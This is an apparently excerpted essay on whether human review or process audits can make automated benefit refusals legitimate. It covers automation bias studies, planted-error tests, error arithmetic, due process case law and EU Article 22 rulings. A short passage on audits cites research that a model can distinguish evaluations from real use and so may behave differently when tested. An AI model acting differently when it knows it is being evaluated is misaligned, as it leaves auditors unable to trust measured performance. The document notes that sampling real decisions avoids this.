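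Studies probably disagree partly because different kinds of people took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. This difference may reflect training or the kind of people West Point admits.

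### Where review helped

Human review can work well with a suitable tool. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can rule for the creditor by default, so a check of the creditor's documents may be the only scrutiny the claim gets. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people checking such documents with and without an AI assistant that supplied citations. Assisted reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and worked 24% to 34% faster. They made 62% fewer errors about how much was owed when the lender wrote off the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. Citations may have helped because reviewers could check the cited passages instead of guessing whether to trust the assistant, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

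A tool can also please its users without improving their work. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built an AI system with Colorado's unemployment insurance staff to draft the questions that staff send to claimants and employers. Staff rated it highly, and its results were substantially better than the agency's past work. But in a randomised trial on historical cases, staff without the tool did just as well and just as fast. Without the trial, the researchers would have credited the tool with an improvement it did not cause. An agency that introduces human review can make the same mistake unless it compares reviewed claims with similar unreviewed ones from the same period.

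### Reading the logs

An inspector can start with how long each review took, which most agencies already record. The benefits agency's plan allows ten minutes a claim. If the logs show that the typical reviewer opens a file and approves it 40 seconds later, she has not read it. The inspector should look at the spread of times and not just the average, because a few half-hour cases can hide thousands of instant approvals.

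A review can be too short to have been done properly, but taking longer doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the decision well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task. But the Los Angeles caseworkers took about as long with suggestions as without them (37 seconds a question against 38), and still followed many wrong suggestions.

The logs should also show how often reviewers overrule the machine. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers defer to the machine, or that it is almost always right and good reviewers rarely need to overrule it. The EDPS describes a risk assessment tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool's recommendation, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone does not establish automation bias, because the officers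 may have agreed with the tool on the merits.

A high overruling rate is just as ambiguous. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. When they departed from the other 30%, some may have spotted something the tool had missed, and others may have made the decision worse. The review also cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, but the overruling rate does not show which ones.

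Two reviewers with the same overruling rate can correct very different numbers of errors. Suppose each checks 10,000 of the agency's decisions on claims, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrules 100, a rate of 1%. The first overrules exactly the 100 wrong decisions. The second picks decisions at random, so on average she corrects one error, misses 99 and creates 99 new ones.

The inspector can learn more from the reasons for overruling. Reviewers should write down why they overruled the machine, and someone else should compare a sample of the reasons with the files. That person can check a reason like "The claimant sent a newer bank statement" but not one like "did not seem genuine". The inspector should also look at whose cases reviewers overrule the machine in. As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out, a lender who overrules a favourable prediction to deny a loan may be discriminating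 where the model did not.

Reviewers' habits also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A single good month after launch is therefore weak evidence about the following year.

### Checking the power to overrule

A written policy may let reviewers overrule the software even though office procedures make it difficult. An inspector can sit with a reviewer and count the steps needed to approve or reverse a decision. If approving a refusal takes one click and reversing it takes a two-page form and a manager's consent, the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that reviewers will reverse fewer wrong refusals. The inspector can then trace 20 recent reversals to the claimants' bank accounts to see whether the money arrived, because another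 part of the system may later undo a reversal.

Managers can also discourage overruling without forbidding it. The EDPS notes that reviewers may hesitate to overrule the machine because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overruling should not hurt a reviewer's career where an office measures staff by the number of cases they finish. At the benefits agency, a reviewer who spends 40 minutes establishing that one refusal is wrong misses her target for the morning. An inspector should ask to see the targets, and ask reviewers privately what happened the last time they disagreed with the software.

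### Planting known wrong cases

Time, reasons and authority show only whether reviewers could catch errors, so the agency can plant errors to test whether they do. It takes 200 old claims that experienced caseworkers have confirmed are valid, changes the software's recommendation on each to "refuse", and mixes them into the ordinary queue. Reviewers know about the test but not which claims are planted. The agency withdraws each planted claim before any letter goes out.

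If reviewers catch 60 of the 200, their catch rate is 30%. Chance affects the count, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 24% to 37%, which is precise enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch most errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, assumes a much higher rate, with reviewers correcting 80% of the real errors that AI flags. The assumed rate affects the results. When staff review only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target if reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors, and 21 reach it if reviewers correct them all.

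The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the cases were targets. Wrongful refusals make up only 1% of the agency's claims. Adding 200 planted errors to a month's 83,000 claims would raise the share of errors to about 1.2%, which reviewers are unlikely to notice. A test batch in which half the claims are wrong would greatly overstate how well the same reviewers catch errors in their normal work.

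Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. If three people who each catch 30% of errors review every claim independently and decide by majority, they catch only about 22%. Letting any one of them reverse the decision raises this to 66%, but nearly triples the number of correct decisions wrongly reversed, compared with a single reviewer.

Planted cases also need a right answer that nobody seriously disputes. A savings calculation has one, but whether a claimant made "reasonable efforts" to find work often does not. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same difficulty about fairness in hiring, where a reviewer may have to apply discrimination law rather than the developer's statistical measure. If experts disagree about the right outcome, it is hard to show that the machine biased the reviewer's decision. The catch rate also applies only to the kinds of error that the agency planted,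 so reviewers who spot every arithmetic slip may still miss a disability that the form does not record.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also overrule decisions that were correct. Suppose the agency's reviewers catch 30% of the 10,000 wrongful refusals and overturn 1% of the 990,000 correct decisions. They correct 3,000 errors, miss 7,000 and create 9,900. The agency ends up with 16,900 wrong decisions, compared with 10,000 from the software alone.

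When reviewers catch 30% of the errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than 3,000 right decisions, or about one in 330. Even if reviewers caught 80% of the errors, overturning 1% of right decisions would result in 11,900 errors, more than the 10,000 without review.

It also matters which decisions the reviewers check. The counts and rates in the table are all assumed. In it, the software makes 800,000 awards, all correct, and 200,000 refusals, of which 10,000 are wrong.

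| Review | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful awards | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Every claim; reviewers catch 30% of errors and overturn 1% of right decisions | 15,000 | 1,900 | 16,900 |
| Every claim; reviewers catch 80% and overturn 1% | 10,000 | 1,900 | 11,900 |
| Refusals only; reviewers catch 30% and overturn 1% | 7,000 | 1,900 | 8,900 |

Reviewing every claim does so badly because the software's 800,000 awards contain no errors, and wrongly overturning 1% of them takes money from 8,000 people entitled to it. Reviewing only the refusals removes that risk and needs a fifth of the staff time. Errors would also make up 5% of the reviewers' queue instead of 1%, so reviewers might catch more of them, although *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found that false alarms rise too. The totals count a wrongful award and a wrongful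 refusal as equally bad, which few people would accept if the refusal makes someone lose her home.

Planted errors can't be used to measure how often reviewers overturn right decisions. The agency could plant right decisions instead, but if reviewers overturn only 1% of them, it would need to plant thousands. It takes less work to have experienced caseworkers redo a sample of the claims that reviewers overruled. If reviewers check every claim, and they catch 30% of wrong decisions and overturn 1% of right ones as assumed, they overrule 12,900 decisions a year, and about 77% of those reversals are mistakes. Redoing even 100 of these claims would be enough to show that most of the reversals are mistakes.

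Another way to reduce automation bias is to withhold the AI's uncertain predictions from reviewers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that doing this with clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the cases in which clinicians missed a condition that was there. An agency that tries this should measure false positives and false negatives again afterwards.

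### What regulators mean by meaningful involvement

European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have an incentive to add a person and say that the restriction no longer applies. Regulators have long said that token human involvement is not enough to avoid the restriction, but they have been less clear about what kind of involvement is.

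The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and as effective when it has a tangible good effect, such as preventing harm. By these definitions, the reviewers who leave 16,900 errors fail, however carefully they work. The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as autonomous when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation, so an agency could not cite it as a legal test.

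The AP's draft guidance, released for consultation in March 2025, concentrates on the conditions for review, including the reviewer's competence, workload and authority, the design of the screen, and training and testing. The AP says reviewers should weigh all the relevant information, including facts that the algorithm lacks. For example, software may flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, when a person could see that he had a dentist's appointment. If reviewers cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. The AP also warns that reviewers have their own biases and that their employer's interests can distort a review, for example when an insurer wants to pay fewer claims.

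An organisation could satisfy most of the AP's conditions and still have reviewers who catch only 30% of errors. Planted cases would reveal the low catch rate, and the conditions would help the organisation work out the cause and what to fix, so the two regulators' approaches work best together.

*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 for fully automated decisions about drivers, including blocking their accounts. Uber is appealing, and says that people are involved in these decisions today and that drivers can challenge them.

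### The duty to ask whether the system is reliable

In Britain, people have specific rights over significant decisions based solely on automated processing, such as the right to obtain human intervention. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. He argues that an older rule of public law can fill part of this gap.

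Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The case was a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an approved plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could select pupils without their help.

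Huq argues that when an official relies on AI, this duty covers the system as well as the facts of the case. The official needs a sufficient basis for thinking the system is suitable and reliable, and the more she relies on it, the more the authority has to find out about it. At the benefits agency, an official who checks a claimant's name and address and then adopts the software's refusal might breach the duty if nobody there has ever asked how often such refusals are wrong. A planted-case test would not answer that question because it measures the reviewers, so the agency would also need evidence of the software's error rate.

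The duty is not currently very demanding. Courts let a public authority decide how far to inquire and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig therefore suggests that courts should look more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because evidence about reliability can become so central to a decision that it would be irrational to decide without it. If courts agree with him, an agency that has never tested its software will be vulnerable to legal challenge, but one that has run a single crude test may not be.

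## Deciding whether checking the process can replace checking each decision

The benefits agency could stop asking officials to approve refusals and have them test the software instead. Most refusals would then take effect without anyone examining them first. To justify enforcing a refusal, the agency would point to its checks on the whole system and invite the claimant, or anyone else, to repeat them. The American law professor Jerry Mashaw proposed an early version of this idea in 1973, when caseworkers still decided the claims.

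### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A claimant has a right to a decision from a lawful procedure that protects her well enough against error, but not to have an official consider her case before the decision takes effect.
2. When there are very many decisions, checking the process protects claimants against error at least as well as having a person approve each decision.
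3. Outsiders can find out whether the checks work without taking the agency's word for it.
4. The checks compare decisions with the right standard of correctness.
5. Therefore, a refusal from a process that passes its checks binds the claimant, even though no person approved it.

A refusal can bind her even if it is wrong, just as a court's mistaken judgment binds the losing side until a higher court overturns it.

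### When a good process makes an outcome right

How far a good process can justify a decision depends on whether there is a right answer independent of the process. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three situations in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent test of the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to meet it. For example, if everyone should get an equal slice of cake, the person who cuts it takes the last slice, which gives them a reason to cut evenly. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent test but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a carefully run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent test. If people freely make a series of fair bets and actually follow the rules, whatever each ends up with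 is fair.

Refusals based on savings are like criminal trials in that each case has a correct answer, which the procedure can miss. The statute and the claimant's bank balance determine whether she qualifies, and the software gets some cases wrong. Better checks would make each refusal more likely to be right. If they cut wrongful refusals from 10,000 to 1,000 and left the assumed 190,000 correct refusals unchanged, the chance that a given refusal is wrong would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. But the 1,000 people still wrongly refused would each have a right to the money.

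Checking the process fully replaces checking each decision when the decisions are made by lottery. Suppose a housing agency has 500 identical flats for 3,000 equally qualified applicants, and software draws the winners. No fact about any applicant makes her the right winner, so the results are right if the draw was random and included each applicant once.

Some benefit decisions fall in between. In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw (1980) thought that most American disability claims that reached a hearing were close, so either decision could count as accurate. His example of a marginal claimant is a 55-year-old semi-skilled man with high blood pressure and chronic back trouble. In a case like that, a fair hearing nearly makes the outcome right, because neither answer is clearly better.

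An agency could abuse this idea by labeling its mistakes as close calls. To guard against that, it can have several experienced caseworkers decide the same claims separately. If they split, the case is close, but if they all disagree with the software, the software probably made a mistake.

### Each person's claim to have her own case considered

If the agency wrongly refuses a woman, she may object that nobody considered her case. American constitutional law once gave this objection great weight. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), officials could not stop a family's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. Recipients could present evidence and confront the witnesses against them before an impartial decision-maker, who had to give reasons.

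Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to disability benefits. Officials had told Eldridge that his benefits would end because medical evidence indicated that his diabetes was under control and his back no longer severely restricted him. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine. The Court held that the Constitution did not entitle him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

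Courts applying *Mathews* weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the government's interest, including the cost of further safeguards. The Court observed that money spent protecting people who probably do not qualify may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) wrote *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. They argue that the test is best understood as protecting the accuracy of the whole system rather than of each case on its own. If they are right, *Mathews* supports the first premise.

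The test can also favour individual review. In the earlier example, officials who checked only the refusals, and caught 30% of the wrongful ones, spared 3,000 people and wrongly reversed 1,900 correct refusals. At ten minutes a refusal, the checks take 33,333 hours, or about 11 hours for each person spared. A court would also count the wrong reversals against the review, but 11 hours is not much time to spend on keeping someone housed. The review looks worth having unless the agency can show that another safeguard would do more with the same staff.

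*Mathews* also leaves people with some claim to individual review. Eldridge could still get a full hearing after his payments stopped, so the dispute was about when he would get it. The Court was also wary of relying on error statistics. The parties' figures for how often officials reversed such decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on what they counted, and the Court remarked that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of a procedure's fairness.

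Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), goes further than the Court. He tentatively proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a prediction calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves the details for later work.

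Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq thinks the important question is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case. Criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions, since they require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. He would have scarce staff test systems instead of reviewing individual decisions, because he expects such "retail" review to make decisions less accurate overall.

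The comparison with criminal courts supports only part of this. A legal system can accept in advance that some verdicts will be wrong, but once a court learns that a particular prisoner is innocent, a tolerable error rate does not justify keeping him locked up. Taylor likewise had a claim to correction however good the system was on average, but she could use it only if someone would look at her file.

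Huq has a better answer to the complaint that machines fail to treat people as individuals. Software can take in as much information about a claimant as an official can, and officials generalise too. But he thinks evidence about a group can be inadequate for deciding what a particular person did. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the friend's mistake needs an explanation, perhaps a problem with her eyesight, but the owner's does not.

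If software refuses a woman's claim because people with similar records usually have undeclared savings, it relies on a guess about her. It could instead check her bank balance, without any official seeing her file. A claimant can therefore reasonably demand that a refusal depend on facts about her, but a human does not have to make the decision.

Good overall figures do not guarantee even that. Mashaw imagines a rule requiring every disability judge to approve between 30% and 40% of claims each month. Approval rates would then differ little between judges. But each claimant would compete with whoever else applied that month, even though the law promises benefits to everyone who meets the definition of disability.

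The first premise therefore needs a qualification. The agency can refuse a claim without a person considering it, as long as the refusal rests on facts about the claimant. Once she disputes it, someone with the power to correct it has to look at her case. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, thinks American administrative law, as it stands, can mostly accommodate automation. He still wants agencies to let people deal with a human being who hears them out and acknowledges their predicament, which a claimant may need even when the software is right.

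### Whether checking the process protects claimants better

Mashaw originally complained that hearings failed the people who most needed them. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) recounts his argument that a hearing before a passive judge works only for a claimant who is "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program, and skillful" at presenting facts, or who has help from someone who is. Few benefit claimants fit that description. In a 1965 study of several hundred people whom welfare offices had turned down, only two knew enough about hearings to use one.

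Mashaw wanted to make agencies responsible for finding their own errors. Agencies would set concrete standards, continually audit their decisions, and send training, money or staff where failures recurred. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) adopted the approach as official advice, recommending that agencies measure the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions and use the results to improve them.

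Appeals cannot replace such measurement, and neither can complaints about content moderation. Ho and colleagues point out that detention affects how likely an immigrant is to appeal, regardless of how flawed the judge's order was.

Mashaw's proposal suits software even better than it suited caseworkers, because software repeats its mistakes exactly. Suppose 6,000 of the agency's 10,000 wrongful refusals come from one fault, such as counting a child's savings as the parent's. A monthly sample of 2,000 claims would contain about 12 of these refusals, enough for caseworkers to notice a pattern. The agency could then fix the fault and rerun old claims. Sampling takes 4,000 hours a year and, in this example, corrects 6,000 refusals, while having officials read every refusal takes 33,333 hours and corrects 3,000.

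The comparison reverses if the errors have nothing in common. A year's samples would then contain only about 240 of the 10,000 wrongful refusals, and the checks would do nothing for the other 9,760 people. In practice, some errors probably share a cause and others don't, so the agency should not choose one method for everything. Sampling would leave about 29,000 of the 33,333 hours, which the agency could spend reading the refusals most likely to be wrong.

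Redoing claims also fails if the checker is missing the same fact as the software. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a study of automating companies' internal reviews, allows a human reviewer to be replaced only if the available evidence contains what the rule requires or the system can ask for more. In the American home care case, a second assessor would have needed the amputee's medical file, or a conversation with him, to see that the form was misleading.

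The timing of the review also matters. In 1980 the US Social Security Administration reviewed a sample of its hearing decisions only after it was too late to correct the mistaken awards. In Mashaw's hypothetical example, reviewing decisions before they take effect prevents errors in 2% of 100,000 cases, while reviewing them afterwards prevents errors in only 1%. If benefits last 60 months on average, the earlier review avoids 60,000 more months of wrong payments. Holding back 5% of cases for three months adds at most 15,000 months of delay. Mashaw suspected that the agency preferred the later review because the delay would fall on people who had already waited a long time.

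The second premise therefore holds for repeated errors but is doubtful for scattered ones. Several scholars who favour process checks make only this limited claim. Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that quality control can "partially replace" the parts of adversarial justice that automation defeats. Marcus and colleagues want judges to draw out the facts and courts to monitor their own error rates, while keeping hearings for people who can use them. American courts mostly continued to equate fairness with the chance to be heard, so neither proposal has become a general constitutional requirement.

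### Who verifies the verifier

Caseworkers who redo a sample can make mistakes or favour their employer. If auditors check the caseworkers, somebody has to check the auditors. Mashaw faced this problem himself. He had expected courts to make sure that agencies used quality checks properly, but by 1980 he was less convinced that courts were right for the job. He sketched an independent "super-bureau" that would monitor benefit agencies and hear complaints about their systems, though it might need a monitor too.

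Human sign-off does not avoid the regress of checkers, because somebody would have to check the officials too. In practice, the regress stops at evidence people can examine without trusting the last checker. A savings calculation rests on a bank statement and a figure in a statute, and a charity acting for the claimant can look at both. Caputo makes a related point about courts that rely on auditors who rely on technical evaluations. People can test that chain against actual outcomes, which they cannot easily do with an official's private reasoning.

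Coglianese compares software to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a food company for storing perishable food too warm must show that her thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. The comparison works for savings but not for "reasonable efforts" to find work, because there is no agreed answer against which to test the software. Another layer of checkers would only add more opinions, so the regress objection still applies in those cases.

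Researchers also disagree about whether checkers must examine a system's internal workings. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous position paper submitted to a machine-learning conference, argues that this is not always necessary. Hospitals let a surgeon operate without a theory of how her mind works, relying instead on her training and exams, on monitoring of her results, and on the power to stop her from practising. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes the opposite side on safety claims and calls for outside evaluators to get deeper access to models before release.

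Checking a sample of past decisions can test a claim about what the software has done, such as "Fewer than 1% of these refusals are wrong." It provides little evidence about whether "This system would never deceive its operators" is true, because that claim covers situations that may not have happened yet.

Even error rates can be misleading when they come from special tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in real use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites research in which an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was fairly good at telling evaluations from real use. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Auditors can avoid this problem by sampling real decisions after the software has made them.

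### Audit as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as audit spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, auditors increasingly examined organisations' systems of control instead of the work itself. Organisations learned to make themselves easy to audit. An audit could then reassure people without showing whether schools taught well or hospitals healed their patients.

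AI audits can fail in the same way. New York City prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a recent bias audit, and requires a public summary. But *The Open-Box Fallacy* points out that the audit gives a rejected applicant no real way to challenge the tool's part in the decision. A bad result also does not automatically suspend the tool. The paper cites a review of 692 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 62 had documents containing a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

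Power's objection applies especially to Caputo's proposal for "deference to audit". An agency would document its system, test its performance, stress-test it, monitor it, log changes and obtain independent verification that it had met the auditing standards. Courts would then presume that the technical part of its decisions was reasonable. An agency that skipped the audit would face more sceptical review. Judges would check whether the agency had followed the audit rules and auditors would check whether the system worked, so judges would not need to understand machine learning.

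Challengers could still overcome Caputo's presumption by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's evaluation missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. His proposal depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of the systems. He concedes that if audit costs rise in step with complexity, the proposal fails and his documentation rules will only add paperwork.

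The right to prove a flaw would help a national charity with a statistician far more than a woman with a one-word refusal. As Mashaw argued about hearings, a right that only skilled and persistent people can use will not protect most claimants. A fairer version would let her dispute her own refusal without having to say anything about the software, and keep the presumption for lawsuits that challenge the whole system.

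Someone judging an agency can test whether its audits are only a formality. She can ask for the last ten faults that auditors found and what the agency changed as a result. She can also have a programmer add a fault to a copy of the software, such as treating a closed bank account as open, and give the copy's decisions to the auditors without telling them. If the auditors approve the copy, their approval of the real system is weak evidence that it works correctly. The third premise holds only where audits pass tests like these.

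### Checks against the wrong standard

Suppose the statute counts only the claimant's own savings, but the agency's manual tells staff to add her partner's. The software follows the manual. Caseworkers who redo a sample of its decisions also follow the manual, so they agree with every refusal. Independent auditors confirm that the software applies the manual correctly 99.9% of the time. Everyone checks honestly and competently, but thousands of people are still wrongly denied their money.

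This can easily happen, because agencies often write their own definitions of quality. Ho and colleagues report that the Social Security Administration requires decisions to be "policy compliant" as well as factually accurate and supported by the record. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals has defined an accurate decision as "deficiency free". Reviewers can use definitions like these to mark decisions consistently, but not to detect a policy that misreads the law.

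Choosing which errors to look for can also distort a standard. In 1980 two authors who had studied Social Security's hearing decisions urged the agency to concentrate its quality reviews on awards. This did not greatly trouble Mashaw, because they had evidence about where the errors were. He warned that other agencies might do the same for political reasons, and that their staff would then learn to award less. Federal reviews of another group of disability decisions had found 20% more errors in denials than in awards. An agency that saves money on every denial has an obvious incentive to concentrate on awards, so an inspector should find out whether it samples denials as thoroughly.

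Caputo uses the term "value laundering" for hiding a political choice inside an apparently technical system. One such choice is how many eligible people an agency may refuse in order to stop one ineligible person from getting paid. He would require agencies to state these choices on the record and explain how they made them. Disclosure lets people argue with a choice, though it does not make the choice acceptable.

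Huq accepts a similar limit on his own proposal. He thinks machine decisions are not currently appropriate where a case involves an ethical or other value judgement, and he doubts that this will change in the foreseeable future. Language models have become far more capable since he wrote in 2020 and can now discuss such judgements fluently, but greater ability alone does not solve the problem, because somebody with authority still has to decide what "reasonable efforts" means.

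The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks checks alone are enough. The fourth premise needs support from outside the verification process. A legislature or regulator has to set the standard openly, and courts must be able to compare that standard with the statute.

### When the argument goes through

*The Open-Box Fallacy* offers a way to combine these requirements by naming six properties a system needs before anyone relies on it for decisions with serious consequences. The right-hand column shows how the benefits agency might meet them.

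| Property | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Limited domain | The software decides savings cases and passes on all others |
| Independent checks | People outside the agency redo a sample of claims |
| Monitoring | The agency tracks errors after launch, not just before |
| Responsible party | A named official answers for the system |
| Contestability | Claimants get reasons and can appeal |
| Revocation | A set error level triggers suspension |

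Each property scores 1 if it is present and properly documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six. If the agency has everything except an appeal route, it scores 0 and may not use the software. An equal-weight average would give it a high score of 0.83. The minimum is the better rule here because excellent monitoring does not help someone who cannot dispute a refusal.

Canale's experiment shows another way averages can mislead. Three AI models reviewed 300 invented company projects, each of which needed several specialist reviews. The best model completed 95% of the individual reviews correctly, but got every review right in only 77% of its project runs.

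The minimum rule gives an agency that lacks one property the same 0 as an agency that lacks all six, so the paper recommends that evaluators also publish the full list of scores. The rule is also very strict. In the paper's rough grading of existing safeguards in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, every field gets at least one low mark. If a low mark counted as 0, all five would fail. The grades describe each field's rules rather than particular products, so a careful hospital could still do better than its field.

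A system could also have all six properties and make far too many mistakes, because the paper leaves it to institutions to decide how much risk to accept. Nor does a named official show that a statute permits the system. With those gaps filled, the argument from process to legitimacy goes through for a particular kind of decision if:

- the law permits software to make it;
- a body with authority has set a public standard of correctness, and competent people who apply it separately nearly always agree;
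- each decision rests on facts about the person concerned;
- measurements show that the checks, together with any individual review the agency keeps, leave fewer or less serious errors than approving each decision would;
- outsiders can repeat the checks on real decisions, and bad results force the agency to fix or suspend the system;
- anyone who disputes a decision can get a person with the power to change it to consider her case.

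The benefits agency could meet all of these for refusals based on savings, but not for most refusals based on "reasonable efforts", because experienced caseworkers would often disagree about the right answer. It could still let software approve claims where the efforts are plainly sufficient, and leave refusals to officials who have time to read the file.

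## Establishing that the law permits the system and the rule it applies

Anyone judging the benefits agency's system has to read the law before looking at the error rate. Having caseworkers redo a sample of claims cannot show whether the law requires an official to make these decisions, or whether the caseworkers and the software misread the statute in the same way.

### What different laws require

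Legislators and governments have three main ways to protect people from automated decisions. They can require a person to make the decision, let the affected person ask for a human to step in afterwards, or require tests and monitoring of the system. Most combine them. In the table, GDPR stands for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

| Rules | When software may decide alone | Access to a person | Checks and disclosure |
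|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | For a contract, under a law that allows it, or with explicit consent | On request, for contracts and consent | Impact assessment |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Generally, with tight limits for sensitive data | On request | Impact assessment |
| EU: AI Act Article 14 | Left to other laws | Overseers while the system is in use | People must be able to override and stop the system |
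| Germany: section 35a | If a law allows it and leaves no discretion | Ordinary objections and courts | Left to other laws |
| US: 2025 federal memo | Depends on each programme's statute | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring |
| Canada: federal directive | At the lower two of four impact levels | Existing appeal routes | Testing, published impact assessment |
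| Australia: federal law | Where a programme's statute allows it | Existing appeal routes | Disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December 2026 |

An agency usually has to satisfy several laws at once. Privacy law may allow it to automate a decision that its benefits statute assigns to a named officer, but the software would still have no legal power to make that decision.

### The European ban and two rulings

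Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. In practice, a benefits agency needs a law authorising such decisions, because a benefit is not a contract and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly consent freely.

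In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the Article 22 ban by dividing a decision between them. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. The Court held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even if the lender makes the final one. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court also held that the ban applies whether or not anyone invokes it, a point lawyers had long disputed.

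The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly," but its ruling makes logs of reviewers' actions legally important. If the benefits agency buys a fraud score from a contractor and its caseworkers refuse nearly everyone who scores high, a court may well treat the score as the decision.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) was about what the affected person can then find out. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on the customer's data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs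 the company's interests against the customer's.

This is fairly easy to do when the rule is simple. A letter telling the woman with too much in savings what balance the software used, and how far that balance was over the limit, would probably be enough. It is much harder for a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, since changing one fact may matter only if others change too.

### The attempt to loosen the ban

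In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in its position paper *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

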